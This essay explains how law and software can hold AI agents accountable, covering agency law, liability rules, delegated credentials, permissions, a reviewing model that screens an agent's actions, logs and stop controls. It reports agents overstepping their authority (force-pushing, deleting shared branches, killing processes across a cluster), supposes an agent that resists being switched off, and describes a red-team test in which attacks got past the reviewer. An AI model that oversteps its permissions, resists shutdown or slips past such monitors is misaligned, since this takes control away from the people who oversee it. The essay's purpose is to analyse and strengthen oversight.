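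*Apparent authority* exists when something Marla did leads the shop to reasonably believe that the assistant may order for her. If she has let the assistant order on her account for years and the shop has never heard of the $500 limit, she has to pay the $620. She can then try to recover the difference from the assistant. This protects the shop and leaves the dispute to Marla and the assistant, who both knew about the limit.

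An assistant who hides a principal's existence or identity becomes a party to the contract along with the principal, because the shop could rely only on the assistant's ability to pay. This liability gives human agents a reason to disclose the principal.

If software replaces the assistant, we can still ask whether a $620 phonograph was within Marla's instruction. The shop will probably get its money, because the order came with her card details and counts as hers. But a program has no assets, so Marla can't recover anything from it, and neither can a shop if the buyer turns out to be fictitious. Marla bears the loss unless she can pass it to a company that built or sold the agent, and Desai and Riedl expect such companies to disclaim perfect operation in their terms of service, as software companies do now.

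### Hidden information, discretion and loyalty

Kolt uses agency law and economics to work out where delegation to AI agents will go wrong, without arguing that agency law applies to them. The main example is an instruction to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months" from an investment of $100,000.

The user has too little information about the agent. It is hard to tell beforehand whether a general assistant can run a shop, and it may be hard to tell afterwards whether it ran the shop well or honestly. A human agent has a duty to tell the principal important facts that the agent knows or should know. Applying this duty to software would require establishing what a model "knows" and whether it reports that accurately. Kolt describes this as an open scientific question.

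The agent also has wide discretion, because the instruction leaves open which platform to use, which customers to approach and how to advertise. Human agents must infer what the principal reasonably wants, and sometimes have to ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principal's goals, so that they ask more often.

The duty of loyalty is harder to apply to AI agents. A human agent may not take a secret cut of the principal's deals, help the other side, compete with the principal or exploit the principal's confidential information. These rules exist because people act in their own interest. Kolt finds limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue anything like self-interest. But for-profit companies build them, and an agent could serve its maker at the user's expense, for instance by using private data to produce personalised advertising.

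Principals normally deal with such problems in three ways, and Kolt argues that each works less well on software. The first is to offer incentives, but bonuses and penalties don't influence a program that doesn't value money. A developer could make it value money, but that would create the conflict of interest that the incentives were meant to prevent. Incentives often wouldn't help anyway, because an agent that misstates a company's returns policy usually lacks competence rather than motivation.

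AI agents are hard to monitor because they act quickly, there can be many of them, and the results of some tasks are hard to grade. Kolt quotes law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price on the "basic tautological challenge" of asking humans to monitor systems that are meant to outperform humans. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they may have the same faults, and their presence may make people less vigilant.

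Enforcement against human agents relies on dismissal, legal penalties or disgrace. Fines and shame have no effect on a software agent, and shutting one down may be expensive if a business depends on it. An agent designed to value its own freedom would also have a reason to resist being switched off.

The argument about enforcement is convincing for the software but much less so for the companies behind it, because they care about money and reputation. Kolt grants that agents can record everything they do, and that researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible on people. For example, a researcher can rerun an agent's task a hundred times with one instruction changed, which a manager can't do with an employee's day. So monitoring is limited mostly by human attention and outsiders' access, rather than by a lack of information.

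### Whose agent is it?

All of this assumes that we know who the principal is. *AI Agents are not ready*, which argues that AI agents are not ready to be agents in the legal sense, disputes this. The company that trained the model, the one that hosts it, the developer who built a product around it and the user all shape what the agent does. Each layer may contain commercial, safety-related or hostile preferences that conflict with the user's interests.

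Marla's shopping agent shows how this could happen. The product sends the model her request along with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that somebody else wrote and Marla can't see. If these instructions favour shops that pay the developer a commission, the $399 phonograph may be the best choice for the developer rather than for Marla.

The paper holds that current agents don't meet a legal agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. In Marla's case, loyalty would rule out favouring the commission without her consent, and disclosure would require telling her about it. Care would mean shopping as competently as a good buyer. Obedience would mean following her instructions and not text that a seller had planted on a product page.

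Agency law can still apply when an agent has several principals. The Restatement has rules for co-principals, and a trustee may have to deal impartially with several beneficiaries. One way to handle conflicts among principals is to get everyone's consent. Marla never agreed to share her agent with a developer's sales department, and Kolt thinks getting consent from everyone would be impractical for an agent with millions of users.

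Some divided loyalty is desirable, though. An agent that served only its user would help a user commit fraud, and Kolt wants agents to take account of third parties and society. A developer who trains an agent to refuse to write phishing emails is right to override the user's preference. The objection to divided loyalty applies much more strongly to hidden commercial preferences than to published safety limits.

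The duties could also fall on the provider, which can consent and pay. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, a framework for testing agents against legal duties, proposes a contract between user, provider and agent that lists the duties alongside spending limits, approved vendors and exclusions. It notes that many companies selling software to lawyers already accept a limited role as agent, because lawyers couldn't otherwise use the product without endangering client confidentiality. Consumers generally don't get such terms, even with a premium subscription, which looks more like a market choice than a technical necessity.

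### How much ordinary software already prevents

Desai and Riedl think people who fear rogue agents often overlook the systems that agents have to work through. They treat agency law as a specification, a list of harms to avoid, and ask which parts of existing software already avoid them. Much of their answer concerns application programming interfaces (APIs), the set formats in which one program can make requests of another. For an agent to buy a book, for example, the shop's system has to accept the order and the bank's system has to accept the payment.

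In the second example, Marla is a historian who asks her agent for works on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. Two sellers' pricing programs have been reacting to each other, and the cheapest copy of a rare book now costs $24 million. (A book about flies did reach that price on Amazon in 2011.) The agent tries to buy it, the card company declines the payment because it exceeds Marla's credit limit, and the agent reports that it failed. For smaller sums, she can set up an alert on her card or dispute the charge afterwards through a chargeback. If one company's agents cause too many returns, shops can refuse to deal with them.

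Desai and Riedl argue that these controls can be stronger than the ones on human agents. A human buyer may conceal a fact and hope not to be sued, while a developer can program software to report it, leaving it little room to do otherwise. Shops can also verify who is paying instead of relying on an assistant's word. They may go to court when an agent hides what it is. In March 2026 a US judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an early order that doesn't decide the case, against shopping agents from the AI company Perplexity that had concealed themselves on Amazon's site.

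Outside commerce, developers rely more on training. They commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, which makes the models likely to refuse a request to plan a bomb threat. An agent that complied would still need something like a calling service, which usually requires a traceable account.

Desai and Riedl disagree with Kolt less than their tone suggests. Both articles reject treating AI agents as legal agents, and both accept that penalties don't discipline software. Desai and Riedl complain that proposals for "inclusivity" and "visibility" give engineers nothing concrete to build. But they concede that computer science has no proper account of loyalty or conflicts of interest, and they want developers to add duties covering both to the values they train into models. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) had already identified this gap.

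The $24 million book is an easy case, however. A credit limit is a permission, and it is usually far wider than the mandate. It would stop that purchase but let through a $900 book that Marla didn't want. Desai and Riedl cite a newspaper columnist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, a purchase no bank would block. Their best examples also come from retail, where banks and shops have spent decades building ways to reverse a payment, but there is no equivalent for a confidential file sent to the wrong person. Desai and Riedl also acknowledge that agents such as OpenClaw, which run commands directly on the user's computer, can get around barriers that depend on which APIs an agent knows about.

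### When a check is worth making

Where existing systems don't catch a mistake, a person may have to. Reviewing an agent's action costs something and gives a chance of avoiding a loss, so a check pays only if

(chance of error) × (loss from the error) × (chance that the check catches it) > cost of the check

In an example with invented numbers, an office's agent places 50 supply orders a day and gets 2% of them wrong, and a wrong order costs $200 on average. A clerk who spends two minutes checking each order catches 80% of the mistakes. At $30 an hour for the clerk's time, each check costs $1 and saves an average of 0.02 × $200 × 0.8 = $3.20. Checking every order therefore saves the office a net $110 a day.

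Suppose the office then lets the agent place 1,000 orders a day. The cost and savings of checking would both rise in proportion to the number of orders, but the office would need more than four full-time clerks to watch software that it probably bought to save labour. If it keeps one clerk working eight hours, each order gets 29 seconds. A check then costs only 24 cents, but if haste and fatigue cut the catch rate to 5%, it saves only 0.02 × $200 × 0.05 = 20 cents. Each day the agent makes 20 mistakes, the clerk catches one, and the office spends $240 to save $200.

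The clerk could instead spend two minutes on each of 240 orders and let the rest through:

| Invented example | Checks a day | Cost of a check | Catch rate | Saving per check | Net result per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 orders, all checked | 50 | $1.00 | 80% | $3.20 | +$110 |
| 1,000 orders, all checked by one clerk | 1,000 | $0.24 | 5% | $0.20 | −$40 |
| 1,000 orders, 240 picked at random | 240 | $1.00 | 80% | $3.20 | +$528 |
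| 1,000 orders, the 240 largest (average loss $500) | 240 | $1.00 | 80% | $8.00 | +$1,680 |

Checking fewer orders properly is much better than glancing at all of them, and checking the expensive ones is better still. The clerk will tire here too, and only experiments on supervisors can provide real catch rates. But large orders leave more room for fatigue. A two-minute check on an average order costs more than it saves once the catch rate falls below 25%, whereas on the largest orders it is worthwhile down to 10%.

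The formula doesn't account for delays or for good orders that the clerk wrongly blocks. It also treats mistakes as unrelated, although copies of one agent may all make the same mistake. If the agent reads "box" as "single item" everywhere, finding one wrong order lets the clerk correct the others, so checking even a small sample is very valuable.

The controls that Desai and Riedl describe matter because a spending cap or a good returns policy reduces the loss from an error instead of relying on someone to notice it. If returns cut the average loss from $200 to $40, a two-minute check saves only 64 cents, and the office can reasonably stop checking ordinary orders.

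The office will also count only the losses it bears. Suppose $150 of every $200 lost falls on suppliers and customers who can't recover it. Each check then saves the office only 80 cents, so it skips a check that costs $1 but would have saved everyone together $3.20. Liability law can correct this by making the office pay for the harm it causes to others.

### Rules that already assign responsibility

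American contract law dealt with automated buying and selling before there were language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it at the time. Despite the name, an electronic agent is a tool and owes nobody any duties. A buyer who uses one can't escape a purchase simply by showing that she never looked at it.

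Section 10(b) of the Act lets an individual undo a transaction if they made an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the error promptly and must not have benefited from what they received. The drafters had in mind a person who types 100 instead of 10 into a shop's website. It is less clear what happens if the person's own AI agent makes the error. Loyal Agents proposes a contract in which complying with this section is a duty the parties cannot waive.

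Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI did so autonomously. This rules out the kind of defence that Air Canada attempted, but it doesn't make the defendant automatically liable. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to the fault of others. Foreseeability may become the main defence, since a company that can't argue that the AI acted autonomously may make a similar argument by saying that nobody could have predicted what it would do. The Restatement also limits a principal's liability for negligence to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

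The European Union's AI Act regulates how AI systems are designed, before anything goes wrong. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Most inbox and shopping assistants fall outside the high-risk category, so the article doesn't cover them.

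Under the 2024 text of the Act, Article 14 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An operator has to check the Act as amended to know whether the duty already applies to a particular system.

### Blame for the person nearest the machine

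A duty to provide human oversight can harm the person who does the overseeing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system that they barely controlled. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's cases, blaming the nearest human protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

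One of the cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had flown mostly with automation suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. Much of the public discussion focused on their errors. Elish doesn't deny them, but argues that the system's design, and the way it had changed the pilots' job, deserved far more of the attention.

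The clerk with 29 seconds per order is in a similar position. If an order for 1,000 printers goes through, the records will show that the clerk approved it, but may not show that the clerk had 999 other orders to approve that day. A manager who wants someone to blame can point to the clerk's recorded approval, and the office has little reason to change anything.

Those who favour holding operators liable reply that liability gives operators a reason to change things. If the office has to pay for wrong orders, it gains from setting a spending cap or giving the clerk fewer orders to check. Kolt argues more generally that liability compensates victims and makes those who develop and operate agents more careful. Kolt also quotes Matthew Oliver's warning that if liability shrank as an agent's autonomy grew, operators could avoid it "by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

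Elish's worry and this reply are compatible if we distinguish the organisation that runs the agent from the employee who watches it. Kolt proposes allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The clerk could do little to prevent the harm and has few resources to put it right. The office could have set a cap, and it has money or insurance. The developer is better placed to fix a model that misreads "box" in every customer's orders. It is harder to decide what liability a home user should bear, because they are both operator and watcher, and may be able to change the permissions but not the model.

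According to interface, a European think tank, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. This suits cars because a government can test and authorise a model of car for a fairly well-defined task. An office agent's tools, system prompt and task may all change in the same afternoon, so it will often be harder to show whose decision caused the harm.

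Each of these arrangements needs somebody to hold liable. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an article whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), sorts agents into those built and deployed by the same firm, those whose developer and deployer are separate but known, and those for which nobody can identify either. Rajagopalan tests agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability on all three groups, and finds that every doctrine fails in the last one because there is no responsible party. Making the software a legal person wouldn't help, because a claimant could sue the agent but couldn't collect any assets from it or make it stop. Rajagopalan looks instead to the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. Aircraft and ships generally have to be registered before they operate, so investigators have an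 owner to look for after an accident.

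## How permissions, records and stop controls work

AI agents have no equivalent of an aircraft register unless engineers build one, and proof of ownership is only one of the possible controls on an action. Before an agent sends an email or sells a share, a system may check who authorised the action, what the agent's permissions allow, whether a standing rule covers the case, and whether a person or a second model approves. The system may then log the action, and someone may still be able to interrupt the agent or undo what it did. Each control helps with only some of the four properties.

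### Signed authorisation

Websites generally attribute everything done in an account to its holder. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, point out that this assumption fails when an agent logs in once and then takes thousands of actions, perhaps for several people. An investigator needs to know which agent acted, on whose authority, with which tools and through which chain of delegation.

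Login systems can already record that an agent acted for a user. They issue tokens, which are pieces of data that a program shows to a service instead of a password. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards, an agent can exchange its own credential and its user's token for an "on-behalf-of" token, which lists the user and the agent in separate fields. A calendar service can then record that Marla's agent moved a meeting, not just that someone using Marla's account did. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which ties a user's signed mandate to the contents of a transaction. A mandate to pay $399 for a phonograph therefore can't authorize a different purchase.

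Signed authorisation mainly serves accountability. It proves who granted the authority, but not that the agent interpreted it correctly.

### One credential from issue to expiry

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) traces the full life cycle of a credential, using the example of Alice, who owns a trading bot called AgentX.

AgentX generates two linked keys, a private one for signing messages and a public one that anyone can use to check the signatures. Alice then issues a signed credential with her identifier, AgentX's identifier, and permission to trade up to $50,000 for 30 days. The record of the delegation goes on a blockchain, a ledger kept in matching copies on many computers.

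A program on the ledger controls the funds. Before each trade, it checks that Alice owns AgentX, that she delegated this permission, that the date falls within the 30 days, and that she has not revoked the delegation. If any check fails, the program blocks the trade. Trades above $10,000 must also wait about 13 minutes, the time the ledger takes to grow by 64 blocks.

**Revocation.** On day 15, a monitor reports that AgentX's response time has risen from its usual 200 milliseconds to 280, more than the 45-millisecond tolerance allows. Someone may have swapped the model. Alice decides to revoke the delegation, but AgentX has already submitted a $50,000 trade. She sends the revocation five blocks after the trade, and it becomes final 20 blocks later, at block 25. The trade could not go ahead until block 64, so the program refuses it.

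The delegation would have expired after 30 days if Alice had done nothing. Expiry is a modest control, but it is the only one here that works even if nobody notices a problem.

Because a revocation takes about four minutes to become final, Alice has to send it within nine minutes of the trade, not at any point in the thirteen-minute delay. One step in the paper's proof treats any revocation sent during the delay as early enough, which is wrong for the last four minutes. Even in the paper's own worked example, a revocation at block 50 might not become final in time.

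The four checks don't include a running total either. Unless the permission itself keeps one, AgentX could make six trades of $9,000 without any delay. The monitor would also have missed a rise of 30 milliseconds. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't solve enforcement. It can prove that an owner is liable, but it can't make that owner pay more than the collateral locked up in advance. If the owner uses a pseudonym, somebody still has to find the person behind it.

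### Adding a sub-agent

Suppose AgentX delegates the sale of a $5,000 holding to a second agent. The sub-agent's credential should permit only that sale and expire soon afterwards. Engineers call this *scope attenuation*, meaning that authority may narrow at each step but never widen. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) explains that enforcing this requires a rule for telling which of two permissions is narrower. Limits of $5,000 and $50,000 are easy to compare, but "read every trade" and "sell one share" are harder because neither includes the other.

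Existing tokens can record a chain of delegation, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) observes that they give the infrastructure no way to calculate and enforce narrower permissions at each step. They also don't restrict combinations of permitted actions or take account of what an agent has already done.

Credentials that are each correctly narrowed can together permit too much. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field by Zhou and Zhang (2026), gives the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two others. Each may buy one item, so together they can buy two without either exceeding its limit. The remedy is a shared count from which each agent must reserve an item before buying. The system has to check the count and make the reservation in one indivisible step, or both agents could reserve the last item.

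The chain can also go out of date. If an attacker takes over AgentX, its sub-agent may still hold a credential that nobody has revoked. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) proposes passing security warnings along the chain, so that a warning about one agent restricts the agents that depend on it before anyone revokes their credentials.

It may also be impossible to trace an agent's authority back to Alice. *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain of several agents trace the authority back to the person who started the chain. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a formal result that one unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent further down the chain.

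In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero suggest that each agent check the work of the agent it hired and pass a signed report up the chain. Alice would then rely on AgentX's ability to supervise its sub-agent, which an outside body could certify. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. Software can't pay damages, so an agent's acceptance of liability is meaningful only if a company would pay them.

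### Permissions and the limits they lose

Permissions help operators steer an agent by ruling out some actions in advance. They also help operators understand the agent, because even an operator who can't predict what it will do can know that it won't delete anything if it has no means to.

Zhou and Zhang show how a sound limit set by a user can fail to reach the service an agent uses. A user lets an agent send one approved summary to one partner. The system records this correctly as a policy but issues a credential that reads only "may send mail". The mail service checks the credential and finds it genuine. No component has malfunctioned, but the service never received the limits on content and recipient, so it would deliver any document to anyone.

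They express the requirement that such a system violates as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E gives every effect those checks would allow, and α translates those effects into the policy's terms. All the translated effects must fall within ⟦P⟧, the set of effects the policy permits. The mail example fails because its checks would allow delivery to a stranger, which the policy doesn't permit, even if the agent never writes to one.

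Permissions can also fit an agent's plan exactly but exceed what the task needs, if the agent chose an intrusive plan. For example, an agent might be able to complete a task either by analysing some records on the user's computer or by sending a larger set to an outside company. If it chooses the second plan, it needs permission to send the records out, even though it could complete the task without it. Zhou and Zhang therefore want agents to look first for a good enough plan within their existing permissions, and to ask for more only if they find none.

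### Standing rules and approval

Standing rules, such as the allow, ask and block settings in Anthropic's products, determine in advance how a whole class of actions is handled. They are predictable, but their safety depends on how the class is defined. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "allow the code formatter" is a narrow rule, but "allow any Python program" permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Usage data show that many people write such broad rules.

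When no rule settles whether an action is allowed, the system can ask a person to approve it. Anthropic calls this manual mode. The approval prompt lets the person steer the system before it acts, and it leaves a record of who agreed. Dykstra argues that the person needs evidence, time and enough authority to refuse, and calls someone who lacks these a "liability sink". Experiments on supervisors suggest that people approve dangerous commands far too readily.

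A second model can review actions instead. This is how Claude Code's "auto mode" works, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the standard setting for most subscribers. An action passes through several layers:

1. Rules that refuse an action or explicitly require a question apply before the reviewing model, according to Anthropic's documentation.
2. Tools that only read, and actions under narrow "allow" rules, go ahead. Auto mode sets aside very broad rules, such as the one for Python.
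3. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because version control keeps earlier copies.
4. The reviewing model judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and the hiring of sub-agents.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the reviewer's two checks. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. In the second, slower check, the model reasons before it answers and reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the slower check reduced this to 0.4%. But adding it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases of overreach, which Anthropic accepted in exchange for fewer interruptions.

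In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's comments or the results of those calls. The agent therefore can't talk the reviewer into approving something, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly. But if an agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

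Sub-agents need an extra check because another agent writes their instructions, which look like a user's request to a reviewer watching only the sub-agent. Anthropic therefore also reviews the task when one agent hands it to another, while it is still clear that an agent chose it.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent may look for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system prompts the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

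### Why "confirm before acting" is not an enforced limit

A user might type "confirm before acting" at the start of a task. The harness adds the sentence to the prompt, but in the basic loop no separate program checks the model's tool calls against that instruction. If the model requests a deletion without first asking the user, the harness carries it out.

The harness itself enforces rules that require a person's approval. The model can request a deletion repeatedly, but nothing is deleted until someone clicks "allow". One way to tell an instruction from an enforced limit is to ask what would happen if the model didn't follow it.

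Auto mode is in between. A second model reads the user's messages, including instructions such as "confirm before acting", and can block the action. But that model also has to interpret the instruction and may get it wrong.

Instructions are still worth writing, since a model that follows them well will avoid many mistakes that its permissions allow. Experiments are needed to find out how reliably agents follow instructions. For actions that would do serious harm, operators need a limit that holds even when the agent doesn't follow its instructions.

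### Three kinds of record

People often look at whatever text an agent leaves behind as "the log", but it may contain three quite different records. One case in Anthropic's internal incident log began with a request to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent searched the shared server for branches matching a pattern and tried to delete them. If such a deletion went through, it might leave records like these (the entries are invented):

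| Record | What produces it | Example | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of actions | The harness or the code server | "14:02:07, deleted branch payments-fix" | Why the agent did it, or whether it had the authority |
| Agent's summary | The model, afterwards | "Removed 12 stale branches" | Whether the branches were stale, or whether there were only 12 |
| Reasoning text | The model, beforehand | "No changes in 90 days, so probably not needed" | Whether this is what actually led to the deletion |

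The log is the best evidence of what happened, if the agent can't alter it. Dykstra wants the agent that proposes a change to have no control over the logging settings, and Anthropic's default rules require the reviewer to block attempts to disable logging. But most people can't make sense of thousands of lines of timestamps, and the log doesn't show who was responsible unless it also identifies the principal, the credential and the rules in force. Tang and Saadé compare the records they have in mind to a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components and helps identify who is responsible for them.

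The summary is the easiest of the three to read, but it is the weakest evidence because the agent wrote it. An operator can use it as a guide to the log. If the summary mentions 12 branches and the server recorded 15 deletions, the operator knows to start with that discrepancy.

An agent's reasoning text can suggest why it acted but can't confirm it, because the text may not match what produced the action. The text is still useful for monitoring. Anthropic notes that checking reasoning can reveal a bad intention behind actions that look harmless, while checking actions can catch a model that hides its reasoning.

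### What a stop control reaches

A stop control helps operators steer an agent, but its effect depends on how far an action has got. Zhou and Zhang distinguish several stages. Revoking an agent's access to a database stops it from reading more data, but not from using data it has already copied. Once the agent has sent a purchase request to a shop, cancelling its credential doesn't cancel the order, because only the shop can do that. Nobody can recall information that a recipient already has.

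Sometimes the operator doesn't know which stage an action has reached. If the connection fails during a purchase, the shop may or may not have processed the order. Revoking the agent's permission prevents another attempt but doesn't show whether the first one went through. Zhou and Zhang recommend treating the item as possibly bought until the shop confirms whether it was.

Ordinary software gives each request a fixed number and reuses that number when it retries, so that a shop can ignore duplicates. An agent may defeat this check by changing its plan after a request fails. If it splits the order in two or tries a different tool, the new request no longer matches the old one, and the shop may deliver twice.

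### How much happens before a stop

A simple model shows why a working stop control may not be enough:

actions completed before a stop = action rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to reach the control + time for it to take effect)

The time it takes to stop an agent includes the time before anyone notices a problem. In a hypothetical example, an agent starts wrongly deleting a file every five seconds. Its operator takes 60 seconds to notice, 30 to decide and 20 to reach the stop control, which takes another 10 to work. By then, two minutes have passed and the agent has deleted 24 files.

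An operator might run fifty such agents that all go wrong together, perhaps because they share an instruction, and delete a combined 600 files a minute. If one control stops them all after two minutes, the operator loses 1,200 files. If each agent has its own control and the operator needs 20 seconds to reach each one, the last agent runs for more than 18 minutes.

| Invented example | Until the last agent stops | Files deleted |
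|---|---|---|
| One agent | 2 min | 24 |
| Fifty agents, one shared control | 2 min | 1,200 |
| Fifty agents, a separate control for each | 18 min 20 s | 6,100 |
| Fifty agents, shared control, operator decides and moves twice as fast | 1 min 35 s | 950 |

A shared control makes a large difference, while a faster operator saves only a fifth of the files. Even an operator who decided instantly and was ready to press the button would lose 700 files, because noticing the problem takes a minute and the control takes another ten seconds to work.

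The model leaves out some things that would make matters worse. An operator may take days to notice a problem, and may take longer when watching fifty agents than when watching one. The model also counts actions rather than their effects. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs, and queued deletions that would have cut off training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. When a few commands can do that much damage, an operator can't step in partway through, so the check has to come before the command runs. In this case, the reviewing model blocked it.

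### Caps, delays and rollback

Operators can do better by changing the parts of the problem that don't depend on human reactions.

A preset **cap** limits the number of actions regardless of when anyone notices a problem. If the fifty agents share a cap of 100 deletions an hour, they reach it after ten seconds and then have to wait. Over eight hours while the operator sleeps, they can delete 800 files instead of 288,000. The cap has to be shared, for the same reason as with the two purchasing agents. A cap also blocks legitimate work on busy days, so somebody will be tempted to raise it.

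A **delay** gives people time that they would not otherwise have. If the system holds each action for a time D, and a stop also cancels whatever it is holding, then

actions that take effect = action rate × (stopping time − D), or zero if D is longer

A ten-minute delay prevents all 1,200 deletions when the operator has a shared control that takes two minutes. With separate controls, the operator reaches only half of the agents in time, and 1,300 deletions still take effect. The delay therefore has to be longer than the whole stopping time, including the time the stop takes to work. Alice's problem was that her revocation took four minutes to work. A delay also slows the agent. The trading example limits this by delaying only large trades, but an operator could instead delay only irreversible actions.

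**Rollback** makes an agent's actions matter less without reducing their number. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, the operator has a month to notice the mistake instead of two minutes. This works only if the agent can't empty the bin and somebody checks it before the month is over. Rollback lets the operator steer after the fact, but it depends on the log, since no one can reverse changes they can't identify. It can't undo disclosures, such as an agent emailing a customer list to a competitor.

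Unlike approval prompts, these controls keep working when the operator is tired or away. But people, not the agent, have to decide in advance which actions need them.

### Matching control to the task

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer a way to make that decision. They list eleven features of a task, of which three matter most: how serious a failure would be (criticality), whether someone can undo the effects (reversibility), and how easily someone can check the result (verifiability).

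How much authority an agent gets depends on how critical the task is and how easily its effects can be undone. The agent can have standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to undo. For high-stakes tasks, it gets permission only when needed and only until the task ends, sometimes after a person has approved. Checking the outcome is enough for minor tasks, but someone must monitor the intermediate steps of long or critical ones.

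**Verification** affects whether to delegate the task at all. Under what they call "contract-first decomposition", a principal delegates a task only if there is a precise way to check the result. If there isn't, the principal divides the task into smaller parts until each can be checked, for instance with an automated test. Applied to four office tasks, the framework gives roughly the following:

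| Task | Critical? | Reversible? | Checkable? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label newsletters | No | Yes | Yes | Standing permission, occasional look at the results |
| Fix an internal program | Somewhat | Yes | Yes, with tests | Standing permission to edit, tests before the new version goes live |
| Pay a $40,000 invoice | Yes | Hardly | Yes, against the order | Permission for this payment only, a person approves |
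| Write a market analysis for the board | Yes | Yes, while it is a draft | Only in part | Separate checks of figures and sources, an expert judges the rest |

The task's features also determine how the system responds when an agent fails. If the task is reversible, the system can automatically reassign it to another agent. If the task is critical and irreversible, the system must stop at once or call a person.

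Tomašev and colleagues want agents to earn more freedom through a good record, but they recognise that an agent could build one by accepting only easy jobs. They warn that people who receive too many requests for approval stop reading them, so the system should interrupt them only for uncertain or serious cases. They also worry that thorough checking will be expensive and that people with less money will have to go without it, so they propose a minimum level of reliability for everyone.

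The framework is most helpful when a task's features all support the same decision, as they do for newsletters. The market analysis is harder because its conclusion can be wrong even if every figure is correct and every source genuine, and dividing the task into checkable parts doesn't make the conclusion checkable. The framework also sets no threshold for what counts as critical, so two managers could apply it to the same invoice and give an agent very different amounts of authority.

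### What has been tested

The reviewing model has the most test results, though Anthropic ran or commissioned the tests of its own product. Besides the 52 cases of overreach, Anthropic reports a two-week pilot in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted artificial attacks in records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against some of these attacks, and Apollo then tried others that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so these rates don't show how often the reviewer fails in ordinary use. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

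Standing rules, version control and on-behalf-of tokens are working technology, which shows only that they do what their designers specified. Many of the newer access controls in Zhou and Zhang's survey are research systems whose guarantees depend on conditions such as accurate descriptions of what each tool does.

The trading credential is a design with mathematical proofs. Ramil and colleagues explain how developers could build it from existing software, but they report no trial of it. Intelligent delegation, liability firebreaks and Dykstra's conditions are proposals, and nobody has shown that organisations using them have fewer or smaller accidents.

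Zhou and Zhang add a requirement that future tests examine both what an agent did and what its permissions would have let it do. An agent whose credential lets it send mail to anyone could pass a thousand trials by writing to the right person each time. The trials would provide some information about the agent's behaviour, but the credential would not stop it from writing to someone else if a different model or a hostile email led it to do so.

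## Experiments on people who delegate to agents and supervise them

The earlier example assumed that the clerk caught 80% of wrong orders. Approval prompts, logs and standing rules all rely on someone noticing a problem and acting on it, and experiments can measure how often people do. In most of these experiments, the researchers script the agent's overreach or plant the errors, so they know what each supervisor should have caught and can compare that with how confident the supervisor felt.

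### Approving every action, relying on a model, or writing rules

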